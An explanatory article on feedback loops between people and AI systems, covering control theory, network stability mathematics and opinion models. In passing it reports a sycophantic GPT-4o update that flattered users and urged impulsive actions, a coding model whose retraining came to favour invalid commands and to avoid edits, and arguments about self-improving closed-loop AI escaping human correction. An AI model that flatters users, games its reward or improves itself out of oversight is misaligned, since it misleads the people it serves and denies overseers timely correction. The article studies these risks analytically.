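# Abrupt change when feedback loops close between people and AI systems

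## Open and closed loops between people and AI systems

People and an AI system form a feedback loop when the system's output changes what people do, and what they do changes how the system later behaves. Most of the vocabulary for describing these loops comes from control theory, the branch of engineering that deals with feedback.

A company puts thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under every answer its chatbot gives. It uses the ratings to train the next version, so the kinds of answers people liked become more common. The answers also influence the people who rate them. If the chatbot tells a user several times that she was right in a quarrel, she becomes surer of it. That firmer belief then affects how she rates the next version, and the company trains on those ratings too.

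Parts of this loop have been documented. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT, after training it partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes this to several changes that together weakened the reward signal limiting sycophancy, and says user ratings probably amplified the shift. Evidence for the step from answer to belief comes from experiments. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with either a flattering or a non-flattering model. After one conversation, those who used the flattering model rated themselves about 25% more "in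 the right" than the others did, and about 10% less willing to make amends. Across the experiments, participants also rated flattering answers 9 to 15% higher in quality. Neither OpenAI nor the researchers followed the same users through several versions of a model, so the last step, from changed belief to changed ratings, is still an inference. Cheng and colleagues present the full loop as a risk and do not claim to have measured it.

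FBSwiki's *Introduction*, part of the online companion to Åström and Murray's textbook on feedback, defines a system as closed loop when its parts connect in a cycle and open loop when something breaks the cycle. The chatbot's training runs in a closed loop because its output affects, through people, what it is later trained on. If the company had trained the model once on a fixed archive and ignored the ratings, the loop would be open. The answers would still affect users, but nothing the users did would affect the training.

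Feedback is positive when it reinforces a disturbance and negative when it opposes one, whether or not the effect is desirable. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) gives an example of each. An online recommendation can fulfil itself because users click on whatever the model ranks highly, while a traffic forecast can defeat itself because drivers jam the recommended route. A chatbot's slight lean towards flattery could produce positive feedback if flattered users reward it, or negative feedback if it irritates them.

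Loop gain, the factor by which a small disturbance grows or shrinks in one trip round the loop, measures how strong the feedback is. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) comes close to measuring it. In the study, 50 people saw arrays of twelve faces for half a second each and judged whether the average expression was more sad or more happy. Exactly half the arrays were sadder, but people answered "sad" 53% of the time. An image-classifying network trained on those answers labelled arrays "sad" 65% of the time. New participants, who had shown no lean beforehand, then judged arrays and saw the network's answer after each of their own. The answers they gave before seeing the network's drifted to 56% "sad" on average, and to 61% by the final block of trials. The lean therefore grew from three percentage points to six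 on average and eleven by the end, a gain of roughly two to four for this one trip.

That number describes the whole arrangement, not the network alone. When Glickman and Sharot trained the network on accurate labels with a three-point lean added, it reproduced the three points. When they trained it on random labels with the same lean, it classified every array as sad, because the lean was the only pattern to learn. The lean did not grow significantly when people took the network's place in the chain. They also stopped after one round and did not train a second network on the second group's answers, so the experiment gives no evidence of how the lean would have developed over many rounds.

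Loop delay is the time a disturbance takes to travel once around the loop. OpenAI counted five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in roughly a year, so that loop's delay is two or three months. Gain and delay together largely determine the regime, or lasting pattern of behaviour. Flattery might settle at a slightly raised level, grow with every version, or oscillate if each correction overshoots and the company then has to correct the model's coldness.

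### What travels round the loop, and how fast

Four loops of this sort matter for AI, and they differ in what they carry and in how long a trip takes.

In a conversation, each pass around the loop takes seconds. The user writes a message, the model replies, and the reply influences the user's next message. The model processes the whole exchange to produce its next reply, but its trained parameters don't change. Dohnány and colleagues argue that a chatbot's tendencies and a person's biases can reinforce each other in this way until a vulnerable user's false beliefs harden.

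When AI systems act on markets or machines, the loop carries actions and their measured results, such as orders and prices, or steering commands and positions. Each pass around the loop takes from milliseconds to minutes. Navigation apps form such a loop because each suggested route alters the traffic that the next suggestion depends on. *Human-AI coevolution* (Pedreschi, Pappalardo and colleagues, 2025) cites a traffic simulation in which these apps could lengthen journeys and raise emissions once the share of drivers using them passed a certain level.

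Retraining on human data feeds records of people's behaviour, such as clicks, purchases, ratings and published text, back into the AI system. Pedreschi and colleagues describe a simulation of predictive policing in which officers went each day to the districts with the highest predicted crime, found more crime because they were there, and fed it back into the predictions. Over time the simulated map of crime stopped resembling the historical one. The simulation's makers corrected for this by adjusting the rule for sending officers to offset the extra crimes that the officers' presence had revealed.

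Retraining loops typically used to take months to close. Kulveit, von Stengel and Leventov wrote in *Predictive Minds* (2023) that a new generation of language model appeared about once a year and that the effects of its predecessor's outputs mostly did not reach its training. By March 2026 the coding company Cursor was retraining its model Composer on live users' reactions and releasing a new version as often as every five hours. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe two times this went wrong. The company had been discarding examples in which the model issued an invalid command, so these were never penalised, and training came to favour invalid commands on tasks where the model was likely to fail. Later, training pushed the model towards asking clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, and the share of responses with edits began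 to fall. Staff noticed through monitoring and changed the reward. Cursor also ran automated tests before every release, but a loop that can close several times a day leaves much less time to notice problems than one that closes every few months.

The fourth loop is the use of AI to build AI. It carries code, experimental results and training data, and each cycle takes weeks to months, depending on how long researchers need to use one model to build a better one. People are still part of this loop because researchers choose what to try and what to keep.

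These loops also nest, with fast ones inside slower ones. For example, a conversation can shift a user's opinion within minutes, the user's rating then reflects that opinion, and the rating enters a training run weeks later. Outsiders can rarely measure these loops, and for most commercial systems neither the gain nor the delay is public. Pedreschi and colleagues point out that the available data usually record what users chose but not which recommendations they had seen beforehand, and that platforms do not disclose how often they retrain.

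### Origins of the worry

According to Hardt, the idea that a prediction can change what it predicts dates back to work on economic forecasting in the 1920s. The worry about machines goes back to Norbert Wiener, the MIT mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) disputed the assumption of his day that a machine can produce only what people put into it, and so stays open to human correction at any time. Checkers programs that learned from past games could already beat the people who had programmed them after 10 to 20 hours of play. He granted that people might eventually understand such a machine, but perhaps long after it had finished its task, when it would be too late to correct it.

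Wiener's central observation is that "human action is a feedback action". The power to stop a machine is of little use to someone who lacks the information to know when to stop it. Wiener compared this to locomotor ataxia, a disorder in which the muscles are sound but the patient cannot stand because he cannot feel where his limbs are. He also imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, whose owner goes bankrupt on unsaleable stock before learning that he should have stopped production six months earlier. The owner learns of the problem too slowly to keep up with production, even if the factory is slow by the standards of electronics. Wiener said that such problems arise whenever two controllers work on very different time scales, whichever is faster. His evidence was a checkers program and some fables, and his argument concerns correction that comes too late, which does not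 imply that the system will change abruptly.

Kulveit and Hadshar (2023) argued in *Why Simulator AIs want to be Active Inference AIs* that a language model trained to predict text already acts on the world, even though it looks like a pure observer, because people publish its text, carry out its plans and adopt its concepts. They drew on active inference, a theory from neuroscience in which an organism can reduce the gap between what it predicts and what it senses either by revising its predictions or by changing its surroundings to match them. In 2023 a language model could fully use only the first method, because it was trained occasionally and on old data. Kulveit and Hadshar expected developers to remove this limit through continuous learning, fine-tuning or live access to the internet.

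In their example of what would follow, a model finds a good way to explain a formula, many users learn it, and the explanation spreads into papers and blogs. The next training run then reinforces whatever internal computation produced the explanation, because that computation now predicts the text better. Over many rounds, training would favour computations that had made the world's text more like their own output. The model would not need goals or intentions for this to happen. Kulveit and Hadshar called the claim that models act through their text close to obvious, the closing of the loop moderately likely, and the consequences speculative. Three years later, the loop has closed as they expected. Kulveit and colleagues had ranked the ways it could close from loosest to tightest: model text leaking into the next training set, fine-tuning on user conversations, and continuous updating on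 users' responses. Cursor's five-hour cycle comes close to the tightest. But Cursor trains on rewards from users, not on prediction error, so its experience does not test the speculative consequences.

### A proposal to limit closed loops

In *Dangers of Closed-Loop AI*, a short post on a forum for AI safety research, Gordon Seidoh Worley (2024) made the most direct policy proposal, a moratorium on autonomous systems without a person in the loop, especially AI that improves itself or trains other AI. He argued that an open-loop system cannot revise its plans in light of results, so somebody else has to improve it, which gives a person the chance to apply judgement, whereas a closed-loop system can improve itself with nobody watching. He guessed that a moratorium might make the world 20% safer, but offered no calculation.

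Worley himself listed the difficulties. No physical system is truly open-loop, because its outputs always affect its inputs somehow. A system can be open at one level and closed at another, like a language model with fixed parameters that still adjusts to what is in its memory. A closed-loop system might appear open until it was beyond control. Two or more open-loop systems can also combine into a closed one, which would be especially awkward for a regulator. Suppose two companies each filter their own model's text out of their training data, but not the other's. Neither company has closed a loop by itself, but each model's output still returns to it through the other model.

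His remaining difficulty is more fundamental. People will keep improving open-loop systems, which makes those systems part of a larger closed loop that includes a person, and they may still become dangerous. The GPT-4o episode supports his point, since people were involved at every stage of that loop. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the company released it because its tests and a trial with users looked good. It had no pre-release test for sycophancy. The failure resembles Wiener's ataxia in that the people had the power to stop but too little of the right information.

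Some readers objected to the proposal. One called it a non-starter because it achieved safety by severely limiting capability, and Worley replied that most AI safety policies do the same. The commenter Jordan Reynolds raised a more useful objection, pointing out that advanced manufacturing plants have run closed-loop controllers containing neural networks since the mid-1990s. Self-driving cars, heating systems and ovens use related methods. Engineers let these loops close but limit how fast, how far and in which direction the controller may move any setting. Reynolds also wanted to count a loop as closed only if some evaluation of the output, not just the output itself, returns as input. This narrower definition would exclude most chatbot conversations. The broader definition is more useful for questions about people and AI together, because the user's reaction can amplify an error whether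 or not anyone has evaluated it.

The industrial precedent makes a blanket ban hard to defend and suggests that bounding the loop is a better aim. But the precedent applies only partly, because a plant engineer knows which temperature to hold and has a sensor for it, whereas nobody has an agreed safe range for how sure of themselves a chatbot may make its users. Breaking the loop would also have drawbacks, since FBSwiki lists keeping a system working as intended while conditions change among the main uses of feedback. Feedback also ended the GPT-4o episode. OpenAI watched early usage and user reactions over a weekend, changed the model's standing instructions on the Sunday night and began restoring the old version on the Monday.

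### Change, suddenness and harm

People who worry about closed loops tend to treat separate questions as one. One question is whether the regime changes, meaning that a loop that used to damp disturbances begins to amplify them or to oscillate. The value of a condition, such as loop gain, at which this happens is called a threshold. Another question is whether the change is sudden. Crossing a threshold can produce a jump, which is a large change of state from a very small change of conditions, or a drift so gradual that nobody notices for months. The traffic simulation had a threshold, but that alone does not show whether journey times jumped or rose gradually beyond it. The GPT-4o update was sudden for its users because the company replaced one version with another in about a day. That suddenness is not evidence that the loop had crossed a threshold, and the company could undo the change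 about as quickly.

Whether a change does harm depends on what the loop amplifies. When Glickman and Sharot paired people with an accurate AI instead of a biased one, the people's own judgements improved.

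## When a loop starts to amplify itself

Whether a disturbance fades or grows over many trips round a loop depends on whether the loop gain is below or above one. The simplest model follows a single quantity x, which might be how far a chatbot's flattery lies above its usual level:

x(t+1) = g·x(t) + u

Here t is the number of trips round the loop, g is the gain, and u is a push on the system that stays the same on every trip, such as raters' preference for answers that agree with them.

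Starting from zero, x equals u after one trip, u + gu after two and u + gu + g²u after three. If g is below one, each new term is smaller than the one before, and the sum approaches u/(1 − g), the level at which the loop loses as much on each trip as the push adds. The loop therefore multiplies a constant push by 2 when the gain is 0.5, by 10 when it is 0.9 and by 100 when it is 0.99. At a gain of exactly one, nothing fades, so x rises by u on every trip. At a gain of 1.01, any disturbance grows by 1% a trip and doubles in about 70 trips.

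Size of x, in multiples of the push u:

| Trips | g = 0.9 | g = 0.99 | g = 1 | g = 1.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.5 | 9.6 | 10 | 10.5 |
| 100 | 10 | 63 | 100 | 170 |
| 500 | 10 | 99 | 500 | 14,400 |

A loop no longer settles once its gain reaches one, but its growth may look almost the same at first. After ten trips around the loop, the total effect at a gain of 1.01 is only about a tenth larger than at 0.99, and with any noise in the measurements an observer could not tell them apart. After 500 trips, the total at 0.99 has levelled off, and the total at 1.01 is more than a hundred times larger.

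A small rise in gain can have a large effect without any change of regime. Raising the gain from 0.5 to 0.55 lifts the final level from 2u to about 2.2u, but raising it from 0.9 to 0.95 doubles the final level from 10u to 20u. Recovery also slows as the gain rises. A one-off disturbance halves in one trip around the loop at a gain of 0.5, but takes about 7 trips at 0.9 and 69 at 0.99.

How long 70 trips take depends on the loop delay. They would take fourteen years at the rate of GPT-4o's updates, about five a year, and about two weeks at Cursor's fastest pace of one release every five hours. The gain of 1.01 is only an illustration, but the comparison shows why a gain barely above one could matter little in a slow loop and a great deal in a fast one.

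A gain can also be negative, as when raters punish a model for flattery and the next version turns out too cold. At a gain of −0.5, the disturbance changes sign and halves on each trip around the loop, so it dies away. Below −1, it still changes sign on each trip but grows. A loop therefore amplifies itself when its gain is above 1 or below −1.

This model is linear, meaning that the gain stays the same however large x becomes, whereas real gains change as x grows. For example, the lean towards "sad" in Glickman and Sharot's face experiment could not have kept growing as fast as it did in that one trip. At a gain of two, a lean of 3 percentage points would reach 48 after four trips, and the highest possible lean is 50, when everyone answers "sad" every time. A gain above one therefore shows that a system will move away from where it started, but gives little indication of where it will end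 up. In the linear model, x also returns to u/(1 − g) from any distance once the gain falls back below one, so hysteresis can arise only when the gain depends on x.

### Stable parts that are unstable together

Most arrangements of people and AI systems contain several loops at once. Suppose x is a user's overconfidence about a quarrel and y is a chatbot's tendency to agree with her, and that on each trip

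x(t+1) = 0.5·x(t) + 0.6·y(t)

y(t+1) = 0.6·x(t) + 0.5·y(t)

The numbers are invented. The user's overconfidence would halve on every trip without the chatbot, and the chatbot's tendency to agree would halve without the user, so each would look stable if tested alone.

If the user starts with an overconfidence of 1 and the chatbot with none, her overconfidence first falls to 0.5, which looks like recovery. It then rises to 0.61, 0.67 and 0.73, passes its original size on the eighth trip and keeps growing by 10% a trip.

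The reason lies in the patterns of disturbance that a trip around the loop simply multiplies by a number. If both parties start at 1, both are at 1.1 after one trip. If one starts at 1 and the other at −1, the pattern returns multiplied by −0.1. These factors are the eigenvalues of the matrix of influences, a table of how strongly each party affects itself and every other party. The spectral radius is the largest absolute value among the eigenvalues, here 1.1, and it replaces the loop gain. If it is below one, every disturbance eventually fades, and if it is above one, some disturbances grow. When none of the influences is negative, the Perron–Frobenius theorem guarantees that the spectral radius is itself an eigenvalue and that its pattern has no negative entries, so the parties can all drift in the same direction. *Multiscale Dynamics of an Adaptive Catalytic Network* (Kuehn, 2019) uses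 this theorem for a model of evolving networks.

If two parties reinforce each other with influences b and c, and their own gains a and d are both below one, the pair is unstable when b·c exceeds (1 − a)·(1 − d). In the example, 0.36 exceeds 0.25. Only the product of the two influences matters, so weakening either one from 0.6 to 0.4 makes the pair stable, though only just (spectral radius 0.99). If the influence runs one way only, the product is zero and the pair is as stable as its parts. If the user reacts against the chatbot's agreement, so that one influence is −0.6, the spectral radius drops to 0.78 and the two swing around their resting point until they settle. *Will a large complex model ecosystem be viable?* (Rohr, Bersier and Arditi, 2025) gives the same kind of condition for two species that benefit each other. Their balance is unstable when the product of the mutual benefits exceeds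 the product of the two species' self-limitation.

If two companies each filter out only their own model's text, neither model directly influences itself, so a and d are both zero. The models still influence each other, and the loop between them amplifies itself when the product of those influences, b·c, exceeds one. A user's trust in a chatbot sets the size of one such influence. In AI research, the corresponding quantity is how much further research each advance makes possible.

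### Connecting parts at random

Nobody can list every influence in a system with hundreds of parts, so researchers asked what happens to a typical system as its parts become more connected. Gardner (1968) studied this in *Critical Degenerateness in Large Linear Systems*, working at the University of Illinois under the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby. He generated random systems of two to ten variables and varied the share of influences between variables that were zero. Each variable on its own returned to rest at a rate picked between 0.1 and 1, and its influences on the others lay between −1 and 1. He used samples because he calculated that his computer would need 2.6 × 10⁹⁴ years to check every possible ten-variable system, even within this limited range.

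In systems of up to about six variables, the probability of stability fell smoothly as connections were added. In systems of seven to ten, the drop happened within a narrow range of connection levels. With ten variables, almost all systems were stable when fewer than about 15% of the possible connections were present, and almost none were stable above that level. With four variables, three quarters of the systems were still stable when 42% of the possible connections were present. With ten variables, the same proportion were stable only up to 17%. Gardner and Ashby reported the same pattern in a 1970 paper on systems of 4, 7 and 10 variables, with stability holding up to a critical level of connection and then suddenly disappearing.

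Gardner attributed the instability to loops. If each part settles by itself, influences that only run down a chain cannot make the system unstable, because the first part comes to rest, then the part it influences, and so on. Instability requires a path of influence that leads back to where it began, and each added connection is another chance to complete one.

In these simulations, the odds that a randomly assembled system is stable change suddenly, but this does not mean that any one system changed abruptly. A system just past the critical level may have a growth rate barely above zero and leave its resting point as slowly as the loop with a gain of 1.01.

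Adding parts makes a system more likely to be unstable, much as adding connections does. *Component response rate variation underlies the stability of highly complex finite systems* (2018) tested 100,000 random systems of each size, all with half of the possible connections. About 5% were unstable with 10 parts, 60% with 20 and 90% with 25, and only two of the 100,000 systems with 38 parts were stable. The study also let parts respond at different speeds. In systems of 25 parts, this made 5,562 unstable systems stable and 2,382 stable systems unstable. In systems of 10, it stabilized 30 and destabilized 131. Varying the speeds therefore doesn't reliably stabilize a system, because the effect depends on the system's size and on which parts are slow.

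In 1972 the ecologist Robert May derived a formula for large systems. Chen, Wang and Liu (2023), in *Stability of Ecological Systems*, lay out his assumptions. There are n parts, and each of them, if disturbed alone, returns to rest at a rate of one. A share C of the possible influences between parts exists. The strength of each is random, positive or negative with equal probability, and has a typical size α (its standard deviation). When n is large, the eigenvalues of the influences between parts fill a disk of radius α√(nC) around zero. Since each part's own damping is one, the system is almost certainly stable if

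α√(nC) < 1

and almost certainly unstable if the left side is greater than one. The left side is a spectral radius, so this is again a threshold of one. May worked with continuous rates of change instead of separate trips, and in that setting a growing disturbance needs an eigenvalue whose real part exceeds the damping. Because the disk is centred on zero, its radius decides this too.

For 100 parts and a typical strength of 0.3, the left side is 3√C. It reaches one when C is one ninth, so the system loses stability once about 11% of the possible influences are present.

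The number of influences that an average part receives, nC, is more informative than the percentage because it is what enters the formula. At a strength of 0.3, the limit is about 11 whatever the size of the system. Two hundred parts that each receive ten influences are therefore as safe as a hundred that do. Keeping the share at 10% while the system doubles, however, would raise the number to 20 and cross the threshold. Halving the typical strength to 0.15 raises the limit fourfold, to 44, because influences with random signs partly cancel and their combined effect grows only with the square root of their number.

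### What structure changes

Ecologists have objected to May's model for fifty years because real networks do not form by chance. Tropical forests and coral reefs contain very many interacting species and still persist. *Lecture notes on random matrix theory* (2026) treats May's system as a toy model and a null model, a baseline for finding what keeps real systems stable. It is then useful to ask which departures from randomness raise or lower the threshold.

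The signs of the influences matter most. In *Stability criteria for complex ecosystems*, Allesina and Tang (2011) kept the strengths random but fixed how the two influences within each pair relate. The last column of this table applies their formulas to 100 parts and a strength of 0.3.

| Influences within each pair | Stable if | Critical share of connections |
|---|---|---|
| Opposite signs, as between predator and prey | α√(nC) < 2.75 | 84% |
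| Random signs | α√(nC) < 1 | 11% |
| Same sign, mutual benefit in some pairs and mutual harm in others | α√(nC) < 0.61 | 4% |
| Mutual benefit in every pair | 0.8·α(n − 1)C < 1 | 4% |

The influences in the top three rows are equally strong on average and add up to zero, so the difference between these rows comes entirely from how the influences pair up. When every influence is positive, none cancel and the square root disappears. Halving their strength then doubles the number of influences each part can receive, whereas with random signs it would quadruple that number.

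Allesina and Tang note that their criteria hold for any system of differential equations at equilibrium, not only ecosystems. A plant and its controller belong in the top row of the table, while a user and a flattering chatbot would belong in the bottom row if each reinforces the other's leanings. Nobody has measured such a matrix for a large population of people and AI systems, so we don't know where that population would fall in the table. But the gap between 4% and 84% suggests that counting connections reveals little without also checking whether they reinforce or oppose each other.

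Thorne (2026), in *Will a Large Complex System be Stable?*, shows why opposite signs help stability. He splits the two influences within each pair into their average and a remainder, which is equal and opposite for the two parties. However strong the remainder is, it passes a disturbance from one party to the other without enlarging the total. Only the averages can enlarge it, and the system is certain to be stable if their combined effect stays below the damping of its most weakly damped part. A system that fails this condition may still be stable. Thorne does not think the result refutes May, because systems without such structure do tend to lose stability as they grow.

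The evidence from real ecosystems mostly supports the critics. Jacquet, Moritz and colleagues (2016), in *No complexity–stability relationship in empirical ecosystems*, calculated influence matrices for 116 food webs from around the world. They found no link between stability and the number of species, the share of possible connections that exist, or the strength of those connections. They then scrambled the matrices one feature at a time. Real food webs contain many weak influences and a few strong ones. When the researchers replaced this distribution with a normal distribution, May's relationship appeared, and complexity accounted for 64% of the variation in stability. Breaking the link between each predator's effect on its prey and the prey's effect on the predator also restored the relationship, but complexity then accounted for 20% of the variation.

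The studies disagree about weak influences. Allesina and Tang found that having many of them makes predator–prey systems less stable, but Jacquet and colleagues found that they were the strongest stabilising feature in their food webs. They suggest that the likely reason is size, since their webs had between 6 and 54 species and the theory describes very large systems. *Trophic coherence determines food-web stability* (2014) examined a smaller set of 46 food webs and found that more complex webs did tend to be less stable, but complexity accounted for less than half of the variation in stability. How neatly the species fell into layers, with each feeding on the layer below, was a better predictor.

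An unequal distribution of connections also works against stability. Chen and colleagues report that, with random influences, the critical share of connections falls in proportion to how unequal the distribution is. A network in which a few AI models each deal with millions of people would therefore tend to be less stable. Dividing a network into groups with few links between them helps moderately if the groups are of similar size and the influences are negative on average. Damping has to be widespread, since food webs become stable only when most of their species strongly limit their own growth.

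A more radical reply to May is that the influences in a real system come from its dynamics and cannot be chosen separately from its network. In *Dynamic stability of complex networks*, Meena, Hens and colleagues (2020) worked out what this implies for models of epidemics, gene regulation, protein interactions and species that help each other. In the epidemic model, a person with many contacts returns to their usual state faster after a disturbance, and each contact affects them less. Someone surrounded by infected people is likely to be ill already, so one more infected contact changes little. With such dynamics, a large network with very uneven connections must be stable. Other dynamics produce May's instability, and in a third class, stability depends on the strength of the damping. Using a single number calculated from the network and the dynamics, they classified about 96% of 2,077 test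 matrices correctly.

Meena and colleagues concluded that most real systems belong to the stable class and that the debate was settled. Their evidence, four types of model run on a handful of networks, is too narrow to support that. Whether systems of people and AI belong to the stable class would depend on whether a heavily connected part responds less to each of its connections. An epidemic has this property because further contacts can't make an infected person more infected. Retraining a model on ratings from ten times as many users has no such built-in limit, though the company doing it could impose one.

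Structure does not always remove the threshold. *Core-halo instability in dynamical systems* proves that, in structured systems as well as random ones, adding connections between subsystems eventually brings the whole to a threshold beyond which it must become unstable, oscillate strongly or both. The threshold is reached when the flows between subsystems overwhelm the stabilising processes inside them. The paper applies its theorems to the network of payments between banks.

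Food webs also offer limited reassurance because the ones ecologists can study are those that have lasted. Combinations of species that could not coexist have disappeared. A newly built network of people and AI systems has not been through this selection. It may have stabilising features, but the persistence of forests and reefs is not evidence that it does.

Losing stability does not always lead to collapse. Rohr and colleagues simulated 1,000 random communities at each of many sizes and, unlike May, followed what happened to the unstable ones. When they capped how far any species could grow, some species died out, but communities that started with more species still ended with more survivors. When all influences between species were positive, every species survived at a new level in about half of the communities, and almost all species vanished in the rest.

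### The first cycle

The models so far assume a fixed network. *Autocatalytic Sets and the Growth of Complexity in an Evolutionary Model*, by Jain and Krishna, lets the network evolve and finds that growth can begin with a single chance connection. The model concerns the origin of life and has 100 chemical species. A link from one species to another means that the first speeds up the production of the second. The model starts with about 25 random links, so most species have none and the rest form pairs or short chains. The populations change until they reach a steady state. Then a new species with random links replaces one of those with the smallest share of the population.

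In one run, links came and went for 1,642 rounds, but their total stayed near its starting value. The network's largest eigenvalue remained zero because no path led from any species back to itself. In round 1,643, a replacement happened to complete a cycle, and the eigenvalue jumped to one. The simplest such cycle is a pair of species that each help to produce the other. Kuehn proves that the eigenvalue cannot lie between zero and one. Every chain of influence runs out after a limited number of steps unless the network contains a cycle, where an influence comes back undiminished because each link has a strength of one.

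From then on, the members of the cycle and the species they fed took over the whole population. The species with the smallest share were now all outside this group, so replacements left the cycle intact. Any newcomer that received a link from the group joined it. By round 2,589 all 100 species belonged, and the number of links had risen several times over. In a comparison run, Jain and Krishna replaced species at random, regardless of population. Cycles formed by chance in that run too, but without selection to preserve them, later replacements destroyed them.

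Jain and Krishna estimated how long each phase lasts. In a network of s species with an average of m incoming links each, the first cycle takes about s/m² rounds to appear, and the group then grows by a factor of about 2.7 every s/m rounds. For their run, this gives 1,600 rounds for the first cycle to appear and 400 for each 2.7-fold increase. Doubling the links would cut the wait for the first cycle to a quarter but the growth time only to a half. Simulations support the growth estimate. Kuehn studied these time scales mathematically but could offer only conjectures with supporting calculations.

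The number of links barely changed during the long quiet phase before the cycle formed, so it would have misled anyone who used it to judge the network. A search for closed paths would have found the cycle in the round in which it formed. However, growth is often harder in reality than in the model. In the model, all links are equally strong and all species suffer the same losses, so any cycle, however small, outgrows everything outside it. Where losses differ, the threshold of one applies again, because a cycle must also return more than it loses on each trip around.

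Once the group had absorbed the whole network, it lost its protection, because the species with the smallest population now had to come from within it. Some of these species were key to sustaining others. In round 4,910, replacing one of them cut many others off from the group at once.

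## Sudden jumps that do not reverse

A self-amplifying system can jump to a new state and stay there only if the reinforcement saturates, meaning that it weakens once the change is large. Otherwise growth would continue until something outside the loop stopped it. With saturation, a system can be bistable: it has two stable states under the same conditions, and its history determines which one it occupies.

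The simplest example is the equation

x′ = r + x − x³

Let x be how far an office's staff lean towards using an AI tool (positive) or against it (negative), and let x′ be the rate at which x changes. The term r represents outside pressure, such as encouragement from managers. The term x represents reinforcement, since people copy their colleagues. The term −x³ represents saturation, which has little effect when the lean is small but outweighs reinforcement when the lean is large.

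The office is at rest wherever x′ is zero. When r is moderate, it has two stable states with an unstable one between them. Even a slight disturbance moves the office away from the unstable state.

| Pressure r | Lower stable state | Unstable state | Upper stable state |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.40 | −1.16 | none | none |
| −0.30 | −1.13 | 0.34 | 0.79 |
| 0 | −1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 0.30 | −0.79 | −0.34 | 1.13 |
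| 0.38 | −0.63 | −0.52 | 1.15 |
| 0.40 | none | none | 1.16 |

Suppose the office starts at −1 with no outside pressure. Raising r to 0.38 moves it only to −0.63, so the staff still lean against the tool. Just past 0.385, the lower stable state meets the unstable one at about −0.58 and both disappear. The office then moves to the only state left, at about 1.15. If the managers now withdraw all their encouragement, the staff settle at 1 and keep using the tool. The office drops back only when r falls below −0.385. This gap between the two thresholds is hysteresis. Mathematicians call this kind of loss of a stable state a fold or saddle-node bifurcation.

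The value 0.385 comes from the growth rate of small disturbances, which is 1 − 3x² near any resting point. This rate is zero when x is about ±0.58, and substituting those values into the equation gives r as ∓0.385. A growth rate of zero corresponds to a loop gain of exactly one.

The table also shows why a jump can come early. As r rises, a smaller shock is enough to carry the office past the unstable state. The shock has to move the office by 1 at r = 0, by 0.45 at r = 0.30, and by 0.11 at r = 0.38.

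A continuous threshold produces no jump. In the equation x′ = rx − x³, x is the office's lean, r is the strength of copying, and there is no outside pressure. Below r = 0, the office rests at zero. Above it, the neutral state is unstable and the lean grows as the square root of r, reaching 0.1 at r = 0.01 and 0.2 at r = 0.04. If r falls again, the lean shrinks back along the same path, so the regime changes without hysteresis. Because the square root rises steeply at first, this could look like a jump if measurements are coarse. A better test is to reverse the condition and see whether the system retraces its path.

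Ecologists have observed such a gap. Rocha, Schill and colleagues (2025), in *Regime shifts and transformations in social-ecological systems*, report that forest turns into savanna when rainfall drops to about 1,500 mm a year, but savanna turns back into forest only when it rises to about 2,000 mm. They also warn that real systems respond to several conditions at once, so the threshold is usually a line or surface of combinations of those conditions, and random variation blurs it.

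### Opinion among people and AI agents

*Human-AI ecosystem with abrupt changes as a function of the composition* (Contucci, Kertész and Osabutey, 2022) examines whether a mixed population of people and AI agents responds smoothly or abruptly as the share of AI agents rises. It adapts the Ising model, which physicists devised to explain magnets. Every agent, human or artificial, holds one of two opinions, such as yes (+1) or no (−1) on whether a patient should have an operation. Agents choose partly at random but tend towards the opinion favoured by the influences on them.

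In the version with only one kind of agent, the average opinion m of a large population settles where

m = tanh(h + J·m + K·m²)

The function tanh is an S-shaped curve that provides the saturation by keeping m between −1 and 1. The bias h is an agent's own inclination. J is the strength of pair influence, in which an agent responds to the opinions of others one at a time. K is the strength of three-way influence, in which an agent responds to two others together, as when a doctor hears a colleague and an AI system discuss a case.

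With only pair influence and no bias, the population stays evenly split until J reaches 1. The lean m then grows continuously from zero, to about 0.17 at J = 1.01 and 0.5 at J = 1.1. With only three-way influence, the equilibrium lean jumps from zero to about 0.95 at K of about 2.016, which takes the population from an even split to 97% saying yes. It jumps because the three-way push is proportional to the square of the lean. A lean of 0.1 produces a push of only 0.01 times K, which is too weak to sustain the lean, while a lean of 0.9 produces a push of 0.81 times K.

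Because m² is never negative, two agents who agree push a third towards yes when K is positive, even if both said no. This is a strange description of persuasion, but the jump does not depend on the asymmetry, because a push proportional to m³ would treat yes and no alike and would still be weak for small leans and strong for large ones.

In the full model, people and AI agents form two groups with their own biases and influences. If all the three-way influences are equal, the share of AI agents does not affect the outcome in the case Contucci and colleagues plotted. If they differ, the collective opinion can flip when the share of AI agents crosses a critical value, however small the change in share. The critical value need not be small. It falls when three-way influence between the groups or among AI agents gets stronger, and rises when three-way influence among people gets stronger.

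A simpler case shows how such a flip works, and that it does not need three-way influence. Suppose AI agents always say yes, and people follow the average opinion with a pair influence of 1.5. If a is the share of AI agents, the people's average opinion m settles where

m = tanh(1.5·[(1 − a)·m + a])

In an example with invented numbers, one stable state without AI agents has 93% of people saying no. As the AI share rises to 8.9%, the percentage saying no falls to 77%. At 9% this stable state no longer exists, and people move to 93% saying yes. They stay there even after every AI agent is removed. The mechanism is general. *Dynamics of feedback Ising model* (Ma, Sudakow and colleagues, 2025) shows that sufficiently strong pair influence already gives two folds, points where a stable state disappears, as the bias varies. The AI agents act as a bias in this example.

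Jumps also require a minimum strength of influence between agents. *Phase diagram and fluctuations in the cubic mean field Ising model* (Can and Dang, 2026) covers every combination of K, J and h for the population with one kind of agent. Below the minimum, the population has a single equilibrium at every bias, and its opinion changes smoothly. Without pair influence, the minimum K is about 1.3. Whether a real population could jump therefore depends on how strongly its members influence one another, which nobody has measured.

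#### How far the assumptions hold

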